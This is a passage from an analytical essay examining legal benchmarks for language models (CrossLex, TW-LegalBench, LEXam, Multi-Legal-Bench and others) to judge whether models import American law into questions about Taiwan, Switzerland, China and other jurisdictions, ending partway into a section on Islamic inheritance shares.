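Confusion between legal systems should produce a different pattern of errors. For example, a model that mixes up China and Germany will still get California right. Claude Opus 4.8 showed this sort of pattern, usually getting two of the three assignments right in the questions it failed.

The citations give a second clue. Yang and colleagues report an average citation score for all the matching questions, right or wrong, and the combined score contains only the part that came from right answers. Subtracting the combined score leaves the part that came from wrong answers. For GPT-5.6 that is 18.7 minus 16.0, or 2.7 points, spread over the 56.3 per cent of questions it failed, which makes an average of about 5 out of 100. The same calculation for other models gives:

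| Model | Citation score when the matching was right | Citation score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 48 | 48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 25 |

Four of these models cited the law about equally well whether or not they matched the conclusions. GPT-5.6 and Gemini cited almost nothing correctly on the questions they failed, although they did well on the joint questions. The most likely reason is that many of their replies were empty, cut short or in a format the scoring program could not read.

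Failures of this kind are common. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, the scoring program compared answers by position, so one missing or shifted line could reduce the score for a whole item to zero. Better software for reading the answers raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a far larger effect in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. One model scored 20.8 per cent on a set of civics questions when their program searched its free text for an answer letter, and 93.9 per cent when they told the model to put the letter in a marked box.

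If every question on which GPT-5.6 got all three assignments wrong was a failure of this sort, it was right in between 76 and 86 per cent of the others, not far below Claude. Only checking the original replies can confirm that assumption, and until someone does, the figure of 43.7 per cent shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-5.6 confuses legal systems.

### Where the confusion looks real

Llama 3.3 70B provides better evidence. On single-jurisdiction questions it was right about China 94.8 per cent of the time, but when it had to pick China's conclusion out of a pool, its score fell to 42.4 per cent. For Germany it fell from 96.1 to 66.0 per cent, and for California from 97.4 to 77.8. Its citations were no worse than usual on most of the questions it failed, so the program could evidently read its replies. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, but the more recent Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 failed 28 and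 37 per cent of the matching questions, respectively, while citing the law as well as usual.

So the binding gap exists in several models, though it is probably much smaller in the best ones than the headline scores indicate. It matters most to someone who wants a comparison, such as a company choosing where to hire. The family in Germany asks about only one country, so the single-jurisdiction scores are a better guide for them. However, a chatbot user gets no list of options, and recognising the German rule in a list is easier than stating it unprompted.

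Llama also scored far higher on California than on China, and 12 of the 17 models did better on California than on China in the matching questions. These gaps may suggest an American bias, but a model can know which rule is Californian without applying it elsewhere. The Californian conclusion may also be the easiest to recognise. In the membership example, it differs clearly from two rules that are nearly the same.

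### Retrieval and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of improving the results. In the first, a search program identified the jurisdiction, searched its laws for passages that shared words with the question, and gave those passages to the model. This helped the models choose the right answer in some settings but had little effect on the combined score. Yang and colleagues infer that a model must also connect each provision with the right conclusion, besides having the relevant text.

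That may be so, and it would fit the idea of a habit that persists even when the model is given the local law. A simpler explanation is that the search missed the right provisions. It ranked passages by shared words, and a question about an "online membership" shares few words with section 108 of the German code, which refers to minors, contracts and ratification. Giving the models the correct provisions directly would show whether the problem was the search or the models' use of what it found.

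Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, worked much better. Yang and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. After training on CrossLex questions, small models cited the law far more accurately and kept their high rates of correct answers. Some matched or beat much larger commercial models on the combined score.

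It is uncertain how far this would carry over to new legal problems. Yang and colleagues used 70 per cent of the benchmark for training and 20 per cent for testing. They kept questions based on the same facts together, but not questions on the same legal issue. Each issue has seven sets of facts, so a model could train on five cases about minors' contracts and then be tested on a sixth. The right provisions would usually be the same, so the model could do well by memorising which provisions go with which of the 55 issues. Testing it on issues left out of training would show whether it had learned to keep the three legal systems apart.

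### Whether the errors lean towards California

Yang and colleagues built wrong options that swap rules between jurisdictions, but did not report how often models chose them or which jurisdiction's rule they chose. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) notes the same omission in CrossLex and other legal benchmarks, and shows how to count these choices, using American states instead of countries.

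Feng asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for three income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered the resulting 153 questions twice. An answer counted as borrowed if it was the same both times, was wrong for the state in question, and matched the current limit in another state. For example, one answer gave New Mexico's limit for infants as 405 per cent of the poverty level, which is New York's limit. GPT-5.6 Sol gave borrowed answers to 25 questions and Claude to 10.

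Feng excluded matches where the model may just have been using an outdated figure. For example, Claude gave 41 per cent as the limit for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's own in 2018. Counting such cases would have made the totals much higher, at 47 and 37. Even the remaining matches don't prove borrowing, because states share many of the same figures and a wrong number can match one of them by chance.

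Feng's results concern numbers rather than rules, but they are relevant to CrossLex. They show that current models sometimes attribute one jurisdiction's law to another even when the question names the right one. Every state in Feng's test is American, so such mix-ups can happen without the influence of a dominant foreign legal system. A model that answers a question about German law with Californian law could be making the same ordinary kind of mistake.

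To test for a bias toward American law using CrossLex, one would compare how often models give California's conclusion for Germany with how often they give Germany's for California, on questions that offered both options. Following Feng, one would first set aside answers that match older German law. China could serve as the third system, but only on issues where its rule differs from Germany's, which excludes minors' contracts.

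Yang and colleagues say they will release their materials once a journal or conference accepts the paper, which would make the count simple. The count would probably be too low, because if GPT-5.5 alone among the three models gave a Californian answer to a German question, that question was left out of the benchmark. An American habit would be easiest to find in the rejected questions.

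## Law examinations in Taiwan, Switzerland and China

CrossLex contains only questions on which three models had already agreed. Examination boards write questions to separate strong human candidates from weak ones, so past law examinations are a better guide to how much civil law a model knows. A model that habitually applied American law to other countries would fail them. The best models now do well on many of these examinations, which is evidence that they don't habitually do this. Some of their remaining wrong answers could still come from applying American rules, and a question from Taiwan shows how hard such errors are to recognise.

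### Sixteen thousand questions from Taiwan

Taiwan has a civil-law system that draws a good deal on German and Japanese law. Its Ministry of Examination publishes past papers with the official answers. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 16,493 four-option multiple-choice questions from the 2020 to 2024 papers, which were taken by aspiring lawyers, judges, police officers and civil servants. Of these questions, 92 per cent concern Taiwan's domestic law.

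Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from December 2025. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of them:

| Model | Constitutional | Criminal | Civil | Administrative | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.4 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.5 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 68.6 | 64.9 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
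| Llama-Taiwan 70B | 71.5 | 65.2 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 60.5 |

A model guessing at random would score 25 per cent. The ministry's admission scores suggest a human pass mark of roughly 70 to 80 per cent, but they also cover subjects such as English and essay writing, so the comparison is rough. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would probably have passed many of these papers.

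Past exam papers circulate online, and the models may have seen them in training. Comparing scores across years partly tests whether this raised the older models' results, because those models came out before most of the 2024 papers existed. Breeze-7B, released in March 2024, scored 39.8 per cent on both the 2020 and the 2024 questions. Llama-Taiwan 70B, released a month later, fell only from 64.6 to 62.3 per cent. Newer models could have seen the papers from all five years, so this comparison is of little use for them.

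Five of the six models in the table did worst on administrative law, which consists of many obscure statutes that change often. All 13 models missed the same 290 questions, which involve 149 statutes, including the act that organises the National Palace Museum and an act that limits farm rents to 37.5 per cent of the harvest. Most of these failures look like knowledge gaps, since it is hard to think of an American rule that would lead a model to a wrong answer about, for example, the museum.

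The scores of the two Llama models fit this explanation. Llama-Taiwan, which had extra training on Taiwanese text, scored higher than a general model nearly six times its size.

### A father's gifts to two sons

One of the 290 questions concerns a widower with two sons. He gives the first son 1.5 million New Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the second son 1.5 million to open a shop. He dies soon afterwards, leaving 3 million in cash. The candidate must work out how much of the cash the first son inherits, and the options are 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.5 million.

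Under Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code, lifetime gifts for marriage, for business or for setting up a separate household count as an advance on the inheritance unless the parent said otherwise when making them. Gifts for study do not count. The 1.5 million for the shop is therefore added back, giving a notional estate of 4.5 million and a share of 2.25 million for each son. Since the second son has already received the shop money, he takes 0.75 million of the cash and his brother takes 2.25 million.

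No model chose 2.25 million. Eleven chose 1.5 million and two chose 0.75 million.

One possible explanation for the popular answer is American law. Section 2-109 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model statute that a number of states have adopted, sets the opposite presumption. A lifetime gift does not count unless the parent declared in writing at the time, or the child acknowledged in writing, that it was an advance. The question mentions no such document, so under this rule neither gift counts and each son gets half the cash. A model that reasoned this way made a rule import.

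Counting both gifts as advances gives the same figure. A model might apply Taiwan's rule that some gifts are advances but wrongly extend it to any large gift to a child. The notional estate is then 6 million and each share is 3 million. The first son has already received 1.5 million, so he takes another 1.5 million. This error is a knowledge gap, because the model applies the right country's doctrine and gets one detail wrong.

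A model could also halve the cash by confusing Taiwanese law with mainland Chinese law, because the mainland's Civil Code has no general rule for counting lifetime gifts. A person who had never heard of advances would divide the cash the same way.

A small change to the facts would separate some of these mistakes. Suppose the father had given the first son only 0.6 million for his studies:

| Gifts that count | First son's cash in the real question | First son's cash if the study gift is 0.6 million |
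|---|---|---|
| Only the shop money (Taiwanese law) | 2.25 million | 2.25 million |
| Neither | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Both | 1.5 million | 1.95 million |
| Only the study money | 0.75 million | 1.2 million |

An answer of 1.5 million to the revised question would show that the model had left out both gifts, but not whether it had relied on American law, mainland law or a simple assumption that brothers share equally. A second version could add a letter in which the father calls the study money an advance. The letter would change the answer under the American rule, but a model that simply halves the cash would probably give the same answer as before.

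The two answers of 0.75 million are easier to interpret. These models may have confused the sons, since 0.75 million is the second son's share, or they may have counted only the first son's own gift. Neither mistake seems to come from American law.

Chen and colleagues note that the inheritance questions that every model got wrong require some calculation. But the arithmetic is very easy, and I doubt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 made mistakes in it. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an option, so their full replies may show which gifts they counted.

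The examiners probably included 1.5 million to catch candidates who had forgotten Article 1173. If many Taiwanese candidates chose it too, the models' choice would be weak evidence of American influence. The ministry publishes overall admission scores but not how candidates answered each question. The example is also unusual, since only 11 of the questions every model missed concern civil law.

### The same questions in English

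Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the 2024 questions into English, using the official English vocabulary of Taiwan's courts. GPT-4o's average score on the translated questions was about the same as in Chinese. If English wording alone drew the model towards American law, the score should have fallen, unless gains elsewhere made up for the loss.

Some results improved in English. GPT-4o, for example, did better in English on the act that requires public servants to declare their property. That act borrows heavily from the American Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the close match between the English and Chinese terms. Another possibility is that the English version led GPT-4o to draw on American law, which gave the right answer because Taiwan had borrowed from it.

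GPT-4o did worse in English on laws that depend on specific numbers, including tax codes, border controls and the rights of disabled people. It may have learned those numbers from Chinese text and been less able to recall them in English, or it may have used another country's numbers. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining its wrong answers.

These differences between statutes may be partly noise. Of the 827 laws and treaties in the whole collection, 534 appear in four questions or fewer, and the translation test used only one of the five years. GPT-4o is also an old model. The test showed no sign of a large general effect of English, but there could still be an effect on particular subjects.

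### Essays for lawyers and judges

Taiwan's future lawyers, judges and prosecutors also write essays, and the benchmark includes 117 essay questions. The official marking schemes list the points that a good answer should make. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked every answer point by point, and Chen and colleagues averaged the two models' scores.

Five of the 13 models reached the threshold for lawyers, but none reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors. The two examinations use the same questions with different weights. To pass this stage, candidates have to finish in roughly the top third for lawyers and about the top 5 to 10 per cent for judges and prosecutors. Qwen3-235B did best, but the top 3 per cent of human candidates for the judges' examination scored more than 100 points higher, out of 800.

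Human examiners had marked the human candidates, so Chen and colleagues warn against reading the result as a contest between models and law graduates. The marks for individual points are more useful:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 166 | 187 | 42 | 185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 160 | 176 | 59 | 185 |
| Qwen3-235B | 115 | 204 | 88 | 173 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 | 171 | 133 | 255 |

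An essay that stated an American rule would normally get the point wrong, or partly right if American and local law overlapped. GPT-5's main weakness was leaving out points that the examiners wanted discussed. It left out 32 per cent of them and got only 7 per cent wrong. Some of the partly correct points could still reflect imported concepts.

### Swiss law and American business law in Zurich

Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a similar benchmark, *LEXAM*, from 340 examinations at the University of Zurich, and have since added newer models. It has 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions, some in German and some in English. A panel of three models grades each open answer against a professor's solution, and the lowest mark counts. In a check on 50 answers, the panel's marks were usually closer to the average of two Swiss-trained lawyers' marks than a third lawyer's marks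 were.

GPT-5 scored highest on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4. Small models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 10. On the hardest standard set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got just over 52 per cent right.

The question format explains much of the gap between that figure and the models' high scores in Taiwan. Each question contains several legal statements, and the model must pick the correct combination of true and false statements from 16 options. Four statements have exactly 16 possible combinations. A model that judged each statement correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in 52 per cent of questions. When Fan and colleagues varied the number of options on one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6 per cent with four options and 45.2 per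 cent with sixteen.

Models did worse on Swiss law than on international law or on general subjects such as legal history and philosophy, as one would expect if they knew less about a small country's law. But language confounds the comparison. Models did better in English overall, and all but nine of the 1,596 open questions on Swiss law in the test set are in German, while 369 of the 510 international questions are in English. Comparing the Swiss questions with only the 141 international questions in German would remove the effect of language, though the subjects would still differ.

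The "international" group also includes a course on American business law, with 87 open questions. Comparing scores on that course with scores on Swiss company law would come closer to comparing American and civil law, but one would still have to account for the language and the difficulty of each professor's questions.

Results from an American law school offer another rough comparison. In 2025, University of Maryland law professors gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) reports that o3 earned grades from A+ to B. The professors repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* The Zurich scores are not on a student curve, so these results can't show whether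 models do better relative to law students in the United States than in Switzerland.

Fan and colleagues also read some of the answers and found recurring faults, including poor legal reasoning, wrong or invented authorities and, in smaller models, weak German. A model could make all of these mistakes without any influence from American law.

### Reciting the exact article

A civil-law answer normally cites the provision it applies, and models did much worse at this than on the examinations. Chen and colleagues collected 14,325 criminal judgments from Taiwan and set aside 535 for testing, five for each of 107 types of offence. Given the facts of a case, a model had to name the relevant provisions and predict the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within three months of the actual prison term in about half the cases, but only 5.7 per cent of its citations were correct. Another 24.1 per cent were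 to provisions that do not exist, and the rest were to real provisions that did not apply.

A small Llama model trained on Taiwanese text had the best citation score, 9.9 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had memorised court judgments. Strict marking may explain part of the low accuracy. The program extracted paragraphs and items as well as article numbers, so it may have counted a citation of the right article but the wrong paragraph as an error.

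In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of memory directly for mainland Chinese law. They collected all 306 national statutes, including older versions, and divided them into 64,849 entries. One task required the model to give a provision's number from its text, and the other required it to reproduce the text from the number.

Of ten models from early 2025, Doubao-1.5-Pro gave the correct article number most often, in 58.8 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were close behind, and Qwen2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1 per cent. All four come from Chinese developers, and the six models from other countries scored lower. When the models also had to give the right paragraph, average accuracy fell by about two thirds.

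In most of the errors that Xu and colleagues describe, the wrong material came from Chinese law. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, it recited Article 62 as well. For other statutes it gave an outdated version, joined pieces of unrelated articles or refused to answer. In one case it replaced a provision on permanent residents with an invented rule about travellers stranded by accidents or equipment failure. These are knowledge gaps, but the task was unlikely to reveal any American influence because it asked for the wording of numbered Chinese articles.

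Lawyers can look up a provision, so a model that recites the law poorly may still give good legal advice. Xu and colleagues also gave the models 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance for other courts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for legal analysis, with 84.8 out of 100, although it was worse than all four Chinese models at identifying articles. Doubao, the best at identifying articles, scored 71.5 for analysis.

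The prompts for these cases told the models how the courts had ruled and asked them to explain the result, which is easier than reaching it. Even a model inclined to decide cases like an American court would have been given the Chinese outcome, so high marks here are poor evidence that it would have reached that outcome by itself.

### Chinese clients and American clients

None of these benchmarks tests the same models on comparable tasks in American law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 264 cases from Chinese judgments and 197 from American federal ones. One model plays a client who describes the case in everyday language and often misunderstands the law. The model under test asks questions for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. A panel of models marks the memo against the court's findings and an expert-written list of legal issues.

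The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.612 for legal reasoning on the Chinese cases and 0.512 on the American ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 26 models, 24 did better on Chinese law. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better on American law.

The average American case has 13.5 facts to uncover and 8.7 legal issues to discuss, while the average Chinese case has 10.9 facts and 6.2 issues. The model has ten turns for either, so the results do not mean that models know Chinese law better. The field of law mattered more than the country. GPT-5.5 scored 0.720 on American torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) but only 0.231 on American privacy law.

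Comparing developers partly avoids this problem, because every model was tested on the same cases. With three very weak models excluded, the 14 models from Chinese developers scored on average 0.09 higher on Chinese law than on American law, while the nine from American developers scored 0.06 higher. That suggests a small home advantage, though the difference varies a lot between models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, it was only 0.04, less than half of GPT-5.5's.

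The Chinese cases were in Chinese and the American ones in English, so the models never had to advise an English-speaking client about Chinese law, the situation where one would most expect American concepts to appear.

In one Chinese case, an injured worker had accepted 4,000 yuan from his employer under an agreement on the day he left hospital, before anyone had assessed his disability. He believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had pressured him into signing. The appeal court rejected that argument but revoked the agreement as grossly unfair. A weak model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, built its memo around invalidity and missed the better argument, gross unfairness. Someone who read only the memo might have suspected that the model had applied a foreign doctrine, but the invalidity theory came from the client.

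## What translated questions and court registries measure

Examiners in Taipei and Zurich write questions for local candidates, but few countries publish enough such questions to fill a benchmark. Researchers who want results for many countries have instead used translations of existing tests or the labels that courts attach to their published decisions. Both methods produce a score for each language or country, which can look like a measure of local law even when the questions or labels involve almost none.

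### American bar questions in other languages

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its professional law section consists of questions of the kind asked on the American bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) lists the seven areas in the multiple-choice part of that exam: constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property, torts and civil procedure. By Kahn-Freund's reasoning, rules in several of these areas transfer poorly from one legal system to another.

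Translated versions of MMLU became a standard test of models in other languages. One widely used version, translated by ChatGPT, covers 26 languages, and OpenAI released another that professional human translators produced in 14 languages.

If a bar question uses the facts of the late machine, and the correct option is that the clause is an unenforceable penalty, a flawless German translation has the same correct option. A model that applies section 348 HGB because the question is in German is marked wrong, while one that applies American law is marked right. On questions like this, a higher score in German may mean that the model is more likely to apply American law when answering in German. A capable model might also identify the text as a translated bar question and reasonably answer under American law, in which case the score measures how well it applies American law in German.

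Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of MMLU depends on one culture or region. They had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, with at least three annotators per question. The annotators judged, by majority vote, that 28 per cent of these questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9 per cent required knowledge of the United States and 8 per cent of the United Kingdom. Singh and colleagues name American law as one of the parts of MMLU specific to the United States, but it also appears in other parts. For example, one accounting question is about when a warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code.

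The 28 per cent figure is only a rough guide to legal bias. Annotators were instructed to count philosophical ideas such as Hume's as cultural knowledge, so the label covers much more than local rules. The sample also included 50 questions from every subject, regardless of the subject's size, so the figure describes the average subject, not the whole test.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the culture-bound questions and on the rest, and compared both rankings with the full-sample ranking. Across all languages, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culture-bound questions and 3.4 on the others. They see this as evidence that culture-bound questions distort the rankings. But only 792 questions were culture-bound, against 2,058 others, so chance would change more ranks in the smaller group. The larger group also makes up most of the full sample, so its ranking was bound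 to be similar. Ranking the models on 792 questions drawn at random would show how much of the difference is noise.

Labelling the American questions lets developers report results on them separately from the rest, which makes comparisons between languages fairer. It doesn't produce a test of German or Brazilian law, because it adds no questions about either.

### Questions from local examinations

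*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) explains that Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) built the *INCLUDE* benchmark from local examinations instead of translating an American test and then trying to remove its bias. These examinations contain questions about a region's own history, politics and culture.

Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. It sorts them into four groups: questions with the same answer everywhere, questions whose answers vary by country, questions about well-documented local facts, and questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources. Frontier models generally did worst on the last group, which could simply mean that their training data had less text on those subjects.

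Every question also has an English translation. If a model answers a Polish question correctly in Polish but wrongly in English, it has the knowledge, and the change of language caused the error. The wrong answer it chose can indicate whether it also fell back on American law. But examiners write wrong options to catch local candidates, as in the Taiwanese inheritance question, so the options will often not include an American rule.

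### One European law in 24 languages

*LEXTREME* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) combines 11 existing datasets into a legal benchmark covering 24 languages. Two of the datasets consist of European Union texts and span the EU's official languages. In one, a model sorts EU laws by topic, and in the other, it picks out names and similar details.

Most of the other datasets come from individual countries and cover few languages. Fourteen of the 24 official EU languages, including Spanish, Swedish and Czech, appear only in EU texts, judging by the jurisdictions that Niklaus and colleagues list. The LEXTREME score for Spanish therefore does not measure performance on Spain's national law. The national material in Portuguese comes from Brazil.

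An EU regulation has the same legal content in Latvian as in French, so if a model handles it worse in Latvian, the cause must be the language. EU texts are therefore a good way to test the effect of language, but they reveal little about how a model handles differences between legal systems. National law does vary where countries implement a directive in their own way, as Teubner expected Britain to do with good faith, but these datasets include only the shared EU text.

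*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested several small or older Gemini and Llama models in 15 languages. Three of its five legal datasets are official translations of EU texts. When Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted key phrases from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, a language model scored its output 3.79 out of 5 in Maltese, 3.77 in English and 3.32 in Greek. Maltese is one of the smallest EU languages, so the amount of text in a language does not fully explain how well a model handles it.

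In another task, Gemini judged whether clauses in online terms of service were unfair to consumers. With the most forceful instructions, its accuracy was between 61 and 66 per cent in all four languages tested. Changing the instructions from the mildest to the most forceful raised its accuracy in English by half, a much larger effect than any difference between the languages.

The largest gap between languages in these legal tests is on the Zurich examinations, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 74 per cent of the English multiple-choice questions correctly and 51 per cent of the German ones. The English and German questions were different and covered different subjects, so this comparison, unlike those using EU texts, can't separate the effect of language from that of the law being tested.

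### Answers printed in the judgment

Many courts publish their decisions in an online registry that records details such as the type of court and the subject of the case. A researcher can turn these records into thousands of questions without paying anyone to write the answers. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) did this with decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Models read the beginning of a decision and named, for example, its form or the type of court that issued it.

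The weakness of this method is that the document often contains the answer. A decision of the French Cour de cassation opens with the court's name, and a Polish judgment is headed with the Polish word for "judgment". To find out how much this mattered, Ovcharov wrote a keyword scan that uses no language model. It searches the first 1,500 characters for the possible answers and returns the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it returns the most common answer.

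The scan distinguished Dutch court rulings from advisory opinions by the Procurator General at the Supreme Court with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for always giving the same answer. It identified the type of French court in 84 per cent of cases, against 33 per cent for a constant answer.

Ovcharov then replaced the answer words with a neutral placeholder and gave the same documents to the same models. These are the percentages of correct answers on the Dutch task for six of the nine models:

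| Model | Answer words visible | Answer words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 52.3 |

The models appear equally good when the words are visible, but Qwen3 32B does little better than random guessing when they are hidden. Claude Sonnet 5's score hardly changes, but it isn't evidence that the model understands Dutch law either, because the documents still contained the name of the Procurator General's office, the source of every advisory opinion.

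The scan alone cannot show whether a model depends on the printed answer. It did well on French courts, but hiding the words there lowered the median model's score by only 1.1 percentage points. Evidently the models could recognise a French court in other ways.

Some of the official labels were also poor. In the task on the form of French decisions, the registry labelled 165 of the 787 documents "other". Most of these were in substance ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation, and the models usually called them judgments. No model matched the registry's label on more than 2.4 per cent of the 165. A reader who trusted the labels would have concluded that the models were bad at French law.

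### Findings that Ovcharov withdrew

A scoring error in an earlier version of Multi-Legal-Bench made it appear that models could hardly recognise the forms of Czech decisions unless they were first given examples. The scoring program compared answers with labels written without accents, so a model that correctly wrote *usnesení* (a procedural resolution) instead of *usneseni* received no credit. After Ovcharov corrected the error, scores rose from between 0.3 and 74.8 per cent to between 69.8 and 93.1 per cent.

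Ovcharov withdrew five findings as a result:

- that the Czech labels were opaque to models without examples
- that Nemotron Super 3 was clearly the best model on the Czech task
- that three examples raised accuracy on that task by an average of 35.8 points, when they actually lowered it by 1.9
- that Ukrainian examples also helped on that task, when they made the results worse
- that examples generally helped most where a model had the most room to improve

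The mistake resembles the probable formatting failures in CrossLex, but it is more worrying for research on American influence because the program penalised models for writing correct Czech. A similar fault in a test of borrowing could make answers in the local language look wrong and answers in English look right.

### Why registry labels cannot reveal American law

Multi-Legal-Bench covers only civil-law countries, so it cannot be used to compare legal traditions. Ovcharov left out the United States and the United Kingdom because their records lacked suitable labels, and Germany because the field for the subject of the case was empty in its records.

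Adding those countries would not be enough, because most of the tasks have no American answer that a model could give by mistake. For example, no American rule would lead a model to mistake a Dutch advisory opinion for a ruling. The task that comes closest to having one is predicting the outcome of French cases from the facts, since a model might decide a case as an American court would. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, was right in 44.2 per cent of those cases, compared with 32 per cent for always giving the most common outcome. But 93 per cent of the decisions come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not re-examine the facts, so a wrong prediction may only mean that the facts contained too little information to predict the outcome.

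Outcome labels also don't record the rule behind the decision. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) trained models to predict whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would approve or dismiss an appeal. Adding Indian Supreme Court cases to the training data improved the predictions. India is a common-law country with very different rules, so the models had probably learned general signs of a weak appeal. With only two possible labels, a model can predict the correct Swiss outcome by applying an Indian rule, and the label won't show the error.

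### Requirements for a test of American borrowing

These flaws suggest what a benchmark would need in order to detect American rules in answers about other countries:

1. Local lawyers write the questions from current local law and check the answer key. Translated bar questions, EU texts and unchecked registry labels all fail this requirement.
2. Each question has a recorded answer under local law, American law and a third system, and the three answers differ. Questions on which the country has itself adopted the American rule are left out.
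3. The countries include common-law as well as civil-law ones. If models bring American rules into Australian answers as often as into German ones, a difference in legal tradition is unlikely to be the cause.
4. Every question names the country and exists in both English and the local language. EU texts in the same two languages can show how much accuracy the change of language costs when the law stays the same.
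5. The researchers try to answer the questions without legal knowledge, using a keyword scan and then a model that sees only the answer options. Ovcharov reports that some legal multiple-choice exams are solvable from the options alone. Where a word gives the answer away, several models should also answer a version without it.
6. The scoring program accepts local spelling and counts unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. People read a sample of both.
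7. Some questions require reasons, and lawyers record which legal test the answer applies, to catch framing imports.
8. Models have no part in selecting the questions.

CrossLex comes close on the second point, but it used models to filter its questions. TW-LegalBench and LEXam avoid that problem by using real exams, but the examiners who wrote them had no reason to include American rules among the wrong answers.

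The benchmark would also have to be large. In the earlier four-option example, 14 American answers in 30 errors was weak evidence. At the same rate, there would be 47 American answers in 100 errors, which guessing would produce only about 3 times in a thousand. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time has to answer 2,000 questions about one country to make 100 errors. If the questions were harder and the model was right 80 per cent of the time, 500 would be enough.

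## Islamic inheritance law

Islamic inheritance law is a good test of whether language models borrow American law, because its answers are exact fractions of an estate and an American probate court would rarely arrive at the same ones. Since 2025, a group based in Qatar has created tens of thousands of inheritance questions for language models. The group wanted to know whether models can apply the Islamic rules, but the errors also give some evidence about whether models fall back on Western ones.

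### Dividing 240,000

The Quran gives certain close relatives a fixed share. A husband takes half of his wife's estate, or a quarter if she left children. A mother takes a third, or a sixth if the dead person left children or at least two siblings. Two or more full sisters share two thirds if there are no children, father or brothers. The rest goes to the residuary heirs, who are mostly men related through men, such as sons, brothers and uncles. A daughter who has a brother joins him as a residuary heir and receives half as much as he does.

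Closer relatives exclude more distant ones, so a son excludes the dead person's brothers and uncles. Excluded relatives can still affect other heirs' shares. For example, siblings reduce the mother's share to a sixth even when the father excludes them.

The fixed shares do not always add up to the whole estate. If they fall short and there is no residuary heir, the relatives with fixed shares divide the surplus in proportion, though a spouse normally gets none of it. If they exceed the estate, every share shrinks in proportion, which is called *'awl*.

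Suppose a woman dies leaving an estate of 240,000 and is survived by her husband, mother and two full sisters. The husband is entitled to 1/2, the mother to 1/6 and the sisters to 2/3 between them. These shares add up to 8/6, which is more than the whole estate. Jurists therefore divide the estate into eight parts instead of six, so the husband receives 3/8, the mother 1/8 and the sisters 4/8.

Most mistakes would leave a recognisable set of figures:

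| Husband | Mother | Sisters together | What produces these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | The Sunni rules, correctly applied |
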